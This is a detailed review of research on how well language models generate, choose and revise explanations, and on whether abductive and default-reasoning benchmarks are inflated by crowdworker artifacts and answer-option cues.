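*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests eight newer language models on 27 datasets, including ART. The others include detective puzzles, medical cases, logic problems, computer faults and scientific hypotheses. In 21 datasets the model receives all the evidence at once, in five it requests evidence, and in one the evidence arrives in a fixed sequence. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. Four are small Gemma and Qwen models, and the larger four are Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

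Each score is based on only 50 items per dataset. A model that gets 30% of 50 items right might get from about 17% to 43% right on a much larger set, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

On ART, models averaged 84.5% accuracy when choosing a hypothesis and 38.2% when writing one. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes, they averaged 82.8% and 47.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly on 94% of the ART items, about as well as people did in the original study.

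Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognizing one. That may be true, but they scored the two tasks by different standards. A model that guesses between two hypotheses will be right about half the time, whereas one that writes an arbitrary explanation will almost always fail. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, 84.5% correct would mean they knew about 69%. Guessing therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

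The other difference is what counts as correct. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each written explanation with a single reference explanation. Its instructions allowed differences in wording but not in substance, and an explanation that named a different cause scored zero. In one ART item, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and the couple then have a relaxing evening on the couch. The correct choice is that they spent the day bicycling at the lake. A day of hiking would explain the evening just as well, but a model that wrote this should score zero under those instructions if the reference answer is the bicycle trip.

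The gap thus shows that models often recognize explanations they would not have written, but the explanations they do write may be just as good. To find out, people would have to judge whether each one explains the observations, as they did in the original ART study. We also don't know how often the judge was wrong, because Salimi and colleagues did not systematically measure its agreement with people, though they read random samples of its verdicts and revised its instructions.

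They also ran some of the choice tasks in a format that let models select more than one hypothesis. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, with drops of 28 points for Qwen 3.5 2B and about 4 for Qwen 3.5 27B. Besides ranking the options, models had to decide whether each one was good enough, and the small models were much worse at this.

### Chain of thought and long cases

For the datasets that supply all the evidence at once, each model answered both directly and after writing out a chain of thought. The effect varied greatly. These are some of the largest changes that Salimi and colleagues highlight:

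| Dataset | Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR (logic problems) | Qwen 3.5 4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| ProofWriter (facts missing from a set of rules) | Gemma 4 E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | Qwen 3.5 4B | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| Matter to Mechanism (materials science) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| UNcommonsense (unusual everyday events) | Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |
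| UniADILR (hypotheses in a logical system) | Gemma 4 E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |

Salimi and colleagues suggest that chain of thought helps when a model must derive the explanation by linking premises or findings, and often hurts when it must come up with an open-ended hypothesis. The results in the table mostly fit this account, except those for UniADILR, a formal task with exact answers on which Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 72% to 76% with chain of thought. Some of the Qwen figures are also unreliable because they cover only completed attempts, and the Qwen models, especially the small ones, often failed to follow the instructions for writing out their reasoning.

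Answers tended to be less accurate after long chains of reasoning. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time with two reasoning steps and 53.1% with eight. On the longest inputs, it was right 27.5% of the time when it answered directly, 85.8% with three or four steps, and 33.3% with eight. Models probably write more when a case is hard, so cutting a chain short might not improve the answer.

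The longest narratives include the puzzles in True Detective, where the model has to name the culprit. In one, a store salesman sees a customer alive at 10:36. Another customer, Justin Tanner, enters the fitting room at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04. At 11:10 the salesman finds the first customer stabbed to death. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna called Justin "a likely suspect", failed to rule out anyone else, and suggested checking the security footage. It then named Ed Puckett as the murderer, although he had left the fitting room while the victim was still alive.

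The best language model solved 73.3% of these puzzles. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that is not a language model and answers without writing any reasoning. It scored 86.7% on ART and 88% on e-CARE, matching many of the language models, but only 36% on True Detective. Short commonsense items evidently do not require weighing many clues against several suspects, so a high score on ART is weak evidence that a model can do this.

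The researchers compared the reasoning behind correct and incorrect answers for three of the larger models. Reasoning that led to correct answers used more of the available observations (72% against 61%) and compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. Whether a model began with the evidence or with a favored explanation made almost no difference. The language model gpt-oss-120b made these assessments too. A written chain of thought also may not match the computation that produced the answer.

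### Requesting evidence and receiving it in stages

In five of the datasets, the model decides which questions to ask or which tests to run before it answers. Four are medical and the fifth covers faults in cloud computing systems. The best score on any of them was 58%, on a set of simulated medical examinations. On the cloud faults, the best model scored 10% and four of the eight models scored zero. Salimi and colleagues ran each case once and switched off the models' built-in reasoning for all the multi-turn tasks, except in Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it could only be set to the minimum. The same models might do considerably better with built-in reasoning switched on.

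The models' questions became less relevant as the cases went on. The share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the start to 25% at the last measurable step for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. This is partly because easy cases end early, leaving only the hard ones at the later steps. The judge also assessed relevance by whether an action moved the investigation toward the correct answer, so a sensible question that ruled out another diagnosis could count as irrelevant.

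When a model's first action was relevant, its final answer was correct 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% otherwise. A model that understands a case is likely both to choose a better first action and to give a better answer, so this gap doesn't prove that the first action improved the final answer.

The fixed-sequence task uses cases from AthenaBench, in which the model must name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's profile, techniques and past attacks. The model receives the evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time.

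The answers the models stuck to were usually wrong. The reported totals imply that the models named the wrong culprit on the first turn in 326 of the 400 episodes. They corrected themselves by the last turn in only 7 of those, and in 2 other episodes they abandoned a correct answer. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never ended up with the right one.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation and fail to update it. A model with too little information about a hacking group could show much the same pattern, because more evidence would not help it identify the group. If the model named the right group when given all the evidence at once, without its earlier answers, that would suggest it had enough information but failed to revise its explanation.

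### Finding a hidden change

Background knowledge matters less when the thing to explain is a formal system. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) presents a test called Elenchos. It gives a model a reference system, such as the lambda calculus (a small set of rules for defining and applying functions), and a second version whose rules may have changed. The model must determine whether anything has changed and, if so, which rules explain the difference in behavior.

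The task resembles checking a calculator that someone may have tampered with. One wrong sum proves there is a fault, but many faults could have caused it. Steiglechner and colleagues tested models ranging from mid-tier to frontier, and found that they often noticed a system had changed but struggled to identify how. The models did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. More reasoning helped modestly, though the researchers call that finding preliminary.

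These results support the claim that finding an explanation is harder than noticing that one is needed, and they do so without the main weakness of the ART comparison. The altered rules are known exactly, so the score does not depend on whether a model happened to think of the same story as a crowdworker. (DeFAb, a benchmark of rules with exceptions, also uses formal checks.)

### Reconciling apparent contradictions

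An explanation can also show how two statements that seem to conflict could both be true. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are compatible if her job is to fetch coffee for her coworkers. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* tests whether models can write such explanations. In the paper, an explanation succeeds if it does not contradict the first statement ("coherence") and, together with that statement, makes the second very likely to be true ("effectiveness").

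Gemma 4 31B, a language model, judged both conditions for 195 pairs of statements from ChaosNLI. In one pair, the first statement is that a group cooked all its food in a single large clay pot, and the second is that the group used multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the pot "was replaced several times as it wore out", which succeeds because the group could still have had only one pot at a time.

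GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 62.6% with reasoning before answering and 62.1% without. The two rates were close because reasoning made its explanations more effective (79.5% against 73.3%) but less coherent (80.0% against 85.6%). With reasoning, its explanations apparently focused more on making the second statement true and so contradicted the first more often.

The other models gained more from reasoning, in some cases more than 25 points. But when models reasoned before answering, their longer answers were more likely to fail. Each doubling in length went with 44% lower odds of success, even after the researchers allowed for differences between models and for how many people had called the pair contradictory. The researchers suggest that the models may be overthinking. Another possible explanation is that some pairs were hard for the models in ways that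 the human votes did not capture.

The success rates may be somewhat too high. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations and agreed on 79 of them. The judge's verdict matched theirs on 65 of those 79, but the reported figures imply that it accepted 21 of the 79 as successful, including 9 that both researchers had rejected. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave broadly similar success rates. This shows that the results do not depend on one judge, but it does not show that either judge agrees closely with people.

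### Sets of rival explanations

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, a model can look for more than one of them. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 all into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, so that 100 becomes 001, divide each number by itself, or always give 1. All three hypotheses fit these observations but can give different results for new cases. Reversing the digits of 12 gives 21, while the other two rules give 1.

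GEAR scores a set of hypotheses in three ways, without a reference answer. Consistency is the share of hypotheses that fit all the observations. Generalizability is the share of new inputs for which a hypothesis makes a definite prediction. Diversity measures how much the predictions differ. For example, if we try "reverse the digits" and "always give 1" on the inputs 10, 12 and 25, the first predicts 1, 21 and 52, and the second predicts 1 each time. They make one distinct prediction for 10 and two each for 12 and 25, an average of 5/3 per input. Two hypotheses that always agreed would average 1, even if they were worded differently.

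The researchers applied GEAR to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, on 1,500 problems in which the model must work out a rule from examples. The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 (35%) fit the observations. Larger models did not necessarily produce more varied hypotheses.

He and colleagues also scored the hypotheses by the usual method, which tests each one on hidden examples of the official rule. About 80% of the hypotheses that fit everything the model had seen counted as wrong. The researchers consider these equally plausible alternatives that the usual method unfairly rejects. Some surely are, but a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be contrived, which GEAR does not measure. For example, "Always give 1, except for numbers that contain a 7" also fits the results for 1, 10 and 100, and GEAR would count it as adding diversity.

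*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough for a computer to list every valid answer. In one kind, the model sees which parts of a system change when another part is disturbed, and it must propose diagrams of what causes what. If disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes only C, then A may affect C only through B, or also directly. Both diagrams fit, so a thorough reasoner would find both.

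The paper reports the share of a model's proposals that are valid, the share that are new, and the share of the full list that the model recovers. Three leading models in 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, recovered at least 99% of the valid diagrams in the original six-part problems. The researchers then gave them a larger problem with 160 valid diagrams and let each model make 160 proposals. Every proposal was valid, but many were repeats. GPT-5 recovered 71% of the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and Grok-4 58%. Drawing 160 times at random from the complete list, with repeats allowed, would recover about 63% of it, so the models were excellent at producing valid explanations but not very systematic about covering the alternatives.

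Asking for more proposals or making the output more random did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models favoring certain answers. If a model gives nearly all its probability to a few hypotheses, more attempts mostly repeat them. This matters when someone relies on a model to generate possible explanations, because all of its suggestions can be valid without including the one that turns out to be true.

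### What makes one explanation better than another

These tests use different criteria for a good explanation, and philosophers also disagree about what makes one good. According to the survey of abduction by Salimi and colleagues, Gilbert Harman thought the choice depends on simplicity, plausibility, explanatory scope and freedom from ad hoc elements, but declined to define these precisely. Test designers need more definite criteria, and most often use consistency with the observations, simplicity, coverage (how much of the evidence the hypothesis accounts for) and likelihood. Only consistency is close to a strict requirement. The others are matters of degree, and improving an explanation by one criterion can make it worse by another.

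Explaining more of the evidence often requires assuming more, which can make an explanation less likely. If Carl left the store frustrated and also complained about the staff, "there were no flour tortillas and the cashier was rude" covers both facts. But it cannot be more probable than "there were no flour tortillas", because it also requires the cashier to have been rude. A test that rewards explanations for covering every detail therefore encourages elaborate stories. Rewarding only probability encourages cautious statements that leave much of the evidence unexplained.

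GEAR's preference for general hypotheses raises a similar problem. The safest hypothesis about the numbers 1, 10 and 100 is a list of the three results. The observations guarantee that the list is true, but it predicts nothing. GEAR follows the philosopher Karl Popper in preferring hypotheses that make more predictions, because we can test them more severely. But each additional prediction also gives a hypothesis another chance to be false.

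Favoring simple explanations is a sensible way to find one good explanation, but it can keep a model from finding all the alternatives. In the HypoSpace problems about genetics, the model writes logical formulas that link the traits of parents to those of their offspring. None of the seven models found any valid formula with more than three logical operators until the researchers asked for formulas of specified complexity. Grok-4 then found 17% of the complex formulas. GPT-5 found only 3% of them, and the share of simple formulas it found fell from 61% to 47% because it used some of its attempts on complex ones.

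"Likelihood" can mean how probable an explanation makes the evidence, or how probable the explanation itself is. The effectiveness score for reconciling contradictions measures only the first. Suppose a hypnotist has ordered Cassie to buy coffee every day. This explanation makes her daily purchases very likely and is compatible with her hating coffee, so it could pass both tests, though it is far less believable than an office errand. The formula in the ART paper multiplies the two probabilities, so an improbable hypothesis can score highest only if it explains the evidence much better than its rivals do.

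Which explanation to prefer can depend on the purpose, even when the probabilities have been calculated correctly. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* points out that a scientist looking for a new hypothesis to test may accept one that the current evidence supports less. A mechanic deciding which part to replace, however, has good reason to choose the most probable fault.

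## Do models succeed by picking up surface cues?

A model that picks the better of two explanations 94% of the time may be judging plausibility, or it may be relying on how the wrong explanations tend to be worded. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Tests written by crowdworkers contain many such cues. But a model that could use them does not necessarily depend on them, and it is hard to tell from a score whether it does.

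### How crowdworkers leave clues

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) explained how cues got into SNLI, the dataset that supplied some of δ-NLI's premises and hypotheses. Crowdworkers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was that there are at least three people on a loading dock, the possible one was that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she is not taking money for any of them.

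A quick way to write a true sentence is to leave out details, a merely possible one to add a purpose, and a false one to add "not". These shortcuts leave recognizable patterns in the wording. "Sleeping" is typical of false sentences because it contradicts almost any activity. So is "cat", probably because many of the captions are about dogs. Length is also a clue. About half the sentences of 12 words or more were merely possible, while about half of those with five words or fewer were true. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample answers for a picture of two dogs running through a field included "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were typical of true sentences throughout the dataset.

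Researchers measure how well such traces predict the answer with a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each test item. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on the words and pairs of words in the hypotheses, without the captions. It labeled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare, so the program must have combined many small clues.

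The researchers divided the test items into those the program had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of three stronger models, which unlike the program were given the captions, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. But the 72.7% score suggests that the best model did not rely only on the program's cues, since a model that did would have got every item in the second group wrong.

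### What an update gives away

The SNLI cues do not carry over directly to δ-NLI, because nearly all the hypotheses it took from SNLI were of the "might be true" kind. But crowdworkers wrote δ-NLI's updates as well, and their habits could reveal which updates were strengtheners. Rudinger and colleagues tested this by training versions of RoBERTa on parts of the items:

| What RoBERTa saw | SNLI part | ATOMIC part | Social norms |
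|---|---|---|---|
| Premise, hypothesis and update | 81.6% | 78.3% | (no premise) |
| Hypothesis and update | 79.7% | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| Update only | 65.1% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Nothing (most common label) | 50.3% | 50.5% | 51.6% |

Whether an update strengthens or weakens depends on the hypothesis, as with the glass and the laundry, so a model that sees only the update should do no better than chance. The extra 15 to 20 points must come from how people wrote the updates, or from updates that hint at the missing hypothesis. One weakener in the social norms part is "You are not financially stable to help out". A reader can guess from this that the norm is about helping someone and that the update is an excuse for not helping.

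The effect is substantial but limited. RoBERTa's score of 65.1% on the SNLI part is what it would get by identifying the labels of about 30% of the updates and guessing the rest.

Removing the premise lowered RoBERTa's score by only about two points on the SNLI part and less than one on ATOMIC. This is weaker evidence that the model relies on surface cues than it seems, because a model can reason correctly about some examples without the premise. We don't need to know that some men are standing among green hills to judge whether holding pitchforks makes them more likely to be farmers. Rudinger and colleagues make the same point about Tweety. "Tweety is a penguin" is enough to defeat "Tweety flies", and it already implies the premise that Tweety is a bird.

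The premise does sometimes matter. The researchers had GPT-2 write updates for SNLI hypotheses without seeing the premises, then asked people to judge each update with and without the premise. In 12.4% of cases, the update seemed correct until the judges saw the premise. If the updates that crowdworkers wrote depend on the premise about as rarely, a model could ignore premises and lose little accuracy on δ-NLI.

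### Models that could ignore context but don't

A strong partial-input baseline shows that part of an item contains enough information for many correct answers, but not what a model uses when it has the whole item. If both the wording and the meaning of an update suggest "weakener", a model can answer correctly by relying on either, and adding more items of this sort would not show which one it used. To find out, we need items in which the wording suggests one answer and the meaning suggests the other.

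Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited 300 items from the SNLI part of δ-NLI by hand. They kept each premise and update but rewrote the hypothesis so that the correct label reversed. They chose items that a simple model had answered correctly, either a RoBERTa model given only the update or a program that uses only words and short phrases.

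In one item, an audience is listening to a concert in the dark, and the hypothesis is that the concert is being held at night. Learning that blackout curtains cover the windows weakens this hypothesis, because the curtains would explain the darkness at any hour. In the rewritten version, the hypothesis is that the concert is being held during the day, and the same update strengthens it. One researcher rewrote the items, and the other labeled them without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

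A model that looks only at the update must give both versions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Given the full input and no further training, RoBERTa was right on 76% of the items that had changed from weakener to strengthener and 75% of those that had changed the other way, compared with 82% of the ordinary test items. The word-and-phrase program also received the full input but got only 24.3% of the rewritten items right, so the new hypotheses had not simply introduced new giveaway words.

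RoBERTa evidently took account of the hypothesis in most cases, even though cues would have helped it predict the labels in its training data. In a small group of items, however, it remained confident in the old answer, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong cues in the update. The experiment does not show whether RoBERTa used δ-NLI's premises, because the researchers never changed them. When they changed the premises of 300 ordinary SNLI items, accuracy ranged from 42% to 90%, depending on the original and new labels.

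A dataset can contain surface cues even if a partial-input baseline performs poorly on it. If strengtheners tended to repeat words from the hypothesis and weakeners did not, a model could tell them apart by word overlap, but a baseline given only the update or only the hypothesis could not detect that overlap.

### Filtering cues out of ART

Bhagavatula and colleagues used adversarial filtering to remove cues from ART. They typically had about four plausible and nine implausible hypotheses for each story, and an algorithm chose one of each. The algorithm split the stories at random into two groups, trained BERT on one and tested it on the other. When BERT correctly chose the plausible hypothesis, the algorithm could replace the pair with another from the same story for which BERT's preference was weaker. It repeated this 50 times, making fewer replacements in later rounds.

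Filtering lowers accuracy most for the model used as the filter. When the researchers used OpenAI's original GPT, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while BERT still scored 72.0%. When they used BERT, as they did for the released dataset, BERT's accuracy fell by about 20 points and GPT's fell to 63.1%.

We can't attribute all of BERT's 20-point drop to lost cues. The algorithm discards pairs because BERT gets them right, possibly without relying on surface cues, and it tends to keep pairs whose official answer is debatable. Filtering can also create cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we deleted every contradiction containing "no" from SNLI, the remaining uses of "no" would mostly be in the other two classes, so the word would become a clue to those.

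Even after filtering, BERT beat chance without seeing the whole story. It scored 59.5% when it saw only the hypotheses, 63.5% when it also saw the first observation, 66.6% when it saw the second observation instead, and 68.6% with both. As with δ-NLI's premises, some of this accuracy is legitimate. Crowdworkers judged that 45% of 1,000 implausible hypotheses could follow the first observation but were unlikely to lead to the second. A reader who saw only the second observation, rejected all of those hypotheses and guessed on the other items would score about 73%, so BERT could have reached 66.6% without using surface cues. Its 59.5% without either observation is more suspicious, although some hypotheses are improbable in any story.

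Another possible cue is resemblance, since the correct hypothesis might be the one that sounds more like the observations. Kadiķis, Srivastav and Klinger (2022), in *Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference*, tested this with 17 small language models. They used each model to convert the sentences into lists of numbers, then picked the hypothesis whose numbers were closer to those of the two observations combined. This was right between 48.8% and 52.7% of the time, so resemblance alone is almost no help in solving ART.

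The resemblance scores did help to predict which models would do well after training. Kadiķis and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each model, and the models then scored between 58.1% and 88.5%. The correlation between these scores and the resemblance scores was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A large version of Google's ELECTRA scored highest on both measures. The researchers recommend the method as a quick way to choose a model, because it takes seconds instead of hours.

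The correlation is not evidence that the trained models relied on resemblance. A model that captures more about meaning might do slightly better on the first measure and much better on the second. The resemblance scores are also so close together that many of the differences could be due to chance. With 1,532 test items, guessing would typically score between about 47.5% and 52.5%.

The larger models that Salimi and colleagues tested in 2026 chose correctly on 88% to 94% of their ART items when answering directly. It is unknown whether surface cues contributed to those scores. ART's 2019 filter was built around BERT, so it removes cues that BERT could exploit, but a much stronger model might notice patterns that BERT missed.

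### Believable rules and the word "not"

The believability of a conclusion can also mislead models. People tend to accept an argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable, which is known as belief bias. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in abductive reasoning. The paper appeared in March 2026 but tested older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3).

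Each of its 216 problems consists of a rule and an observation, such as "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white". The model chooses among a hypothesis (the balls were in the bag), its negation (they were not) and "Neither is a good explanation". Here the hypothesis is the correct answer, because together with the rule it would explain why the balls are white.

Abe and colleagues sorted the problems by whether the rule agreed with common sense, contradicted it or did neither. "All people that had a fun time are smiling" counts as believable, and "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy" as unbelievable. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 47% of the problems with believable rules and 35% of those with unbelievable ones. The other three models also did worse on unbelievable rules. After eight worked examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama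 3, the only model that did well overall, scored 74% on believable rules and 73% on unbelievable ones.

This is weak evidence of belief bias. With 66 problems of each kind, GPT-4's gap amounts to eight problems. Changing "all" to "no" can also make a believable rule unbelievable, so some of the difference could come from the logical form. Most importantly, the labels describe the rules and not the conclusions, so the results suggest that models reason less accurately from strange premises but do not directly show whether models prefer hypotheses that sound true.

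Negation had a clearer effect in the study. When the rule or the observation contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 chose the negative hypothesis 68% of the time, although it was correct in only 17% of those problems. Abe and colleagues compare this to the known human error of favoring negative conclusions when the premises are negative.

Another explanation for part of the effect is that GPT-4 often chose what followed from the two statements instead of what would explain the observation. From "No white things were in the bag" and "These balls are white", it follows that the balls were not in the bag, but that does not explain why they are white, so the official answer is "neither". A model that treated every problem as deduction would have reason to choose the negative option in half of the problems that contain a negation, but GPT-4 chose it much more often than that. The negative hypothesis also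 comes second in all the prompts the paper prints, so a preference for the second option could have contributed. Shuffling the options would have ruled this out.

### Large models that see only the answers

Today's large models usually take these tests without training on them first, so they have less chance to learn patterns specific to a dataset. They may still exploit cues in the test itself. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. All did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options.

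The researchers read 180 of the models' written chains of thought to see how they chose answers. Some used shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these tricks were associated with wrong answers. More often, the models ruled out false options, recalled relevant facts, or tried to infer the question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, it recovered the original meaning in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly.

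Balepur and colleagues note that reconstructing a question from its possible answers is a kind of abduction. A strong model might do something similar with ART. Given only the hypotheses that a store had no flour tortillas and that a cashier was rude, it could construct a story about a failed shopping trip, though it could not infer that Carl needed tortillas. A high partial-input score is therefore even harder to interpret for a large model than for RoBERTa, because it can reflect skill. The model's written reasoning gives some help in distinguishing skill from reliance on surface cues. That reasoning passed several checks of whether it matched the models' answers, but it may still omit what determined them, and the researchers could not rule out that some questions were in the models' training data.

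Answer options also help models that can see the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above what they scored on the same questions without options. When they had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they could answer without them.

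These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and mathematics, so the figures cannot be assumed to hold for ART or δ-NLI. But they suggest another reason why the models that Salimi and colleagues tested were much better at choosing explanations than at writing them. Some of the advantage may come from comparing the options, which does not help someone who needs an explanation and has no options to choose from.

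### Which controls exclude which cues

Researchers can change a test in several ways so that a particular cue no longer predicts the answer. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model probably did not depend on that cue, but it may have depended on another.

| Control | What it excludes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits that reverse the answer | Cues in the part that stays the same | Giveaway words in the edit |
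| Reworded versions | Dependence on particular words or memorized sentences | Patterns that survive rewording |
| Invented words | Remembered facts about real things | Negation words and sentence patterns |
| Freshly generated items | Memorized questions and answers | Patterns built into the generator |

Minimal edits are especially good at exposing a cue in a single item. In one ARC question, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model switched to the glass bottle.

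Rewording a problem tests whether a model's success depends on how the crowdworker phrased it. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 problems from ART and δ-NLI. DeBERTa, a small model trained on these tasks, scored 85.6% on the original ART problems and 73.5% on the reworded ones. On the SNLI part of δ-NLI, its score fell from 76.8% to 70.4%.

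They also measured consistency, the probability that a model gets two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%. If it gets every wording right for 80% of the problems and every wording wrong for the rest, its consistency is 100%. If instead it gets 80% of the wordings of each problem right, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. On the SNLI part, RoBERTa was 84.6% accurate and 90.1% consistent, after a correction for how the researchers had chosen the problems. So for about one pair of wordings in ten, it got one right and the other wrong. High consistency means little if accuracy is low, as with an early GPT-3 model that was 88% consistent on the same problems but only 51% accurate.

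All the models in that study are now outdated, so it shows what rewording can reveal but not how sensitive current models are to it. DeFAb, the benchmark of rules with exceptions, also includes reworded versions. Rewording only partly protects against memorization, because a model that saw a problem and its answer during training might still recognize the story in different words.

A model that has not memorized a test item can still answer it from a remembered fact about the world. Any model has learned that penguins cannot fly, and can use that fact to answer correctly about Tweety without reasoning from the premises. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found a similar shortcut in models that label texts. When short narratives about well-known people lacked the evidence for a label, the models used remembered facts instead, so a label could be true of the person but unsupported by the text.

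Invented words such as "Wumox" prevent this, but models can still take cues from the other words in the sentence. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used invented names throughout, yet when an update sounded negative but had no effect on the conclusion, Llama 3.1 70B still called it a weakener 84% of the time.

Freshly generated items cannot have been in a model's training data, but a generator may follow patterns as regular as a crowdworker's. In Allaway and McKeown's questions about the Wumox, for example, the position of "not" determines the answer in the four patterns that mention another animal. If "not" appears only in the second sentence ("Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees"), the conclusion becomes less likely. If it appears in both, there is no impact, and otherwise the conclusion becomes more likely. A model trained on enough of these items could learn this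 rule and answer without assessing whether facts about one animal are evidence about another. Replacing "do not sleep in trees" with "sleep only on the ground", for instance, would break the pattern.

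## Can models reason with rules that have exceptions?

Test items about everyday situations test two abilities at once. In one δ-NLI item, an old man is crafting something in his workshop, and the update that he is wearing pajamas makes it less likely that he is working. A correct answer requires both knowledge of when people wear pajamas and a grasp of how a new fact can undermine a conclusion. To test only the second ability, researchers state every rule and exception explicitly. A solver, a program that applies rules mechanically, can then work out the right answer, so the answer no longer depends on crowdworkers' judgments.

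Xiu, Xiao and Liu (2022), in *LogicNMR*, built an early test of this kind on Reiter's default logic. They illustrate the idea with John, who usually spends Saturday evening at his club. We can write the example as two rules:

1. If it is Saturday evening, John is at his club, unless he is injured.
2. If John has had a car accident, he is injured, unless we know that he escaped unhurt.

| What we know | Is John injured? | Is John at his club? |
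|---|---|---|
| It is Saturday evening. | No reason to think so | Yes |
| He also had a car accident yesterday. | Yes | Rule 1 no longer applies |
| He also escaped the accident unhurt. | No reason to think so | Yes |

The accident creates an exception to the first rule, and John's lucky escape is an exception to that exception.

A solver finds these answers by testing possible sets of conclusions. For each set, it deletes every rule whose exception is in the set, ignores the "unless" part of the remaining rules, and works out what follows. It accepts the set if the result matches it. In the second row, when the solver tries the set in which John is injured, it deletes rule 1 and reduces rule 2 to "if John has had an accident, he is injured". The result matches, so it accepts the set. When it tries the set in which John is unharmed and at his club, rule 2 still implies that he is injured,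 so it rejects the set.

LogicNMR's rules combine adjectives at random, as in "if someone is dynamic then he is cute, unless he is petite", so common sense doesn't help. After training on such items, three small models of the time (RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2) got at least 94% right. But a RoBERTa model trained only on items with one update scored 99.6% on other one-update items and only 50% to 60% on items with two to five updates, so it had not learned a general method. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, scored 94.1% without special training. Researchers have therefore moved on to harder tests.

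### What follows from "dogs have tails"

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, August 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 patterns of inference with generics. A typical question asks whether we can reasonably infer that David has a tail from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". Other patterns include the Nixon and penguin cases, and some contain irrelevant exceptions. For example, we should still infer that Fido is hairy if we learn that he has only three legs. Each pattern had 20 questions, plus matching ones about invented kinds such as "zarpies".

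On 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 93.5%. The right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. Phi-2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, both small models, scored almost exactly that.

For eight patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked matched questions about what follows deductively. These are the average results for the simplest pattern, here with a cat called Chuck:

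| Premise about cats | Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. | Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
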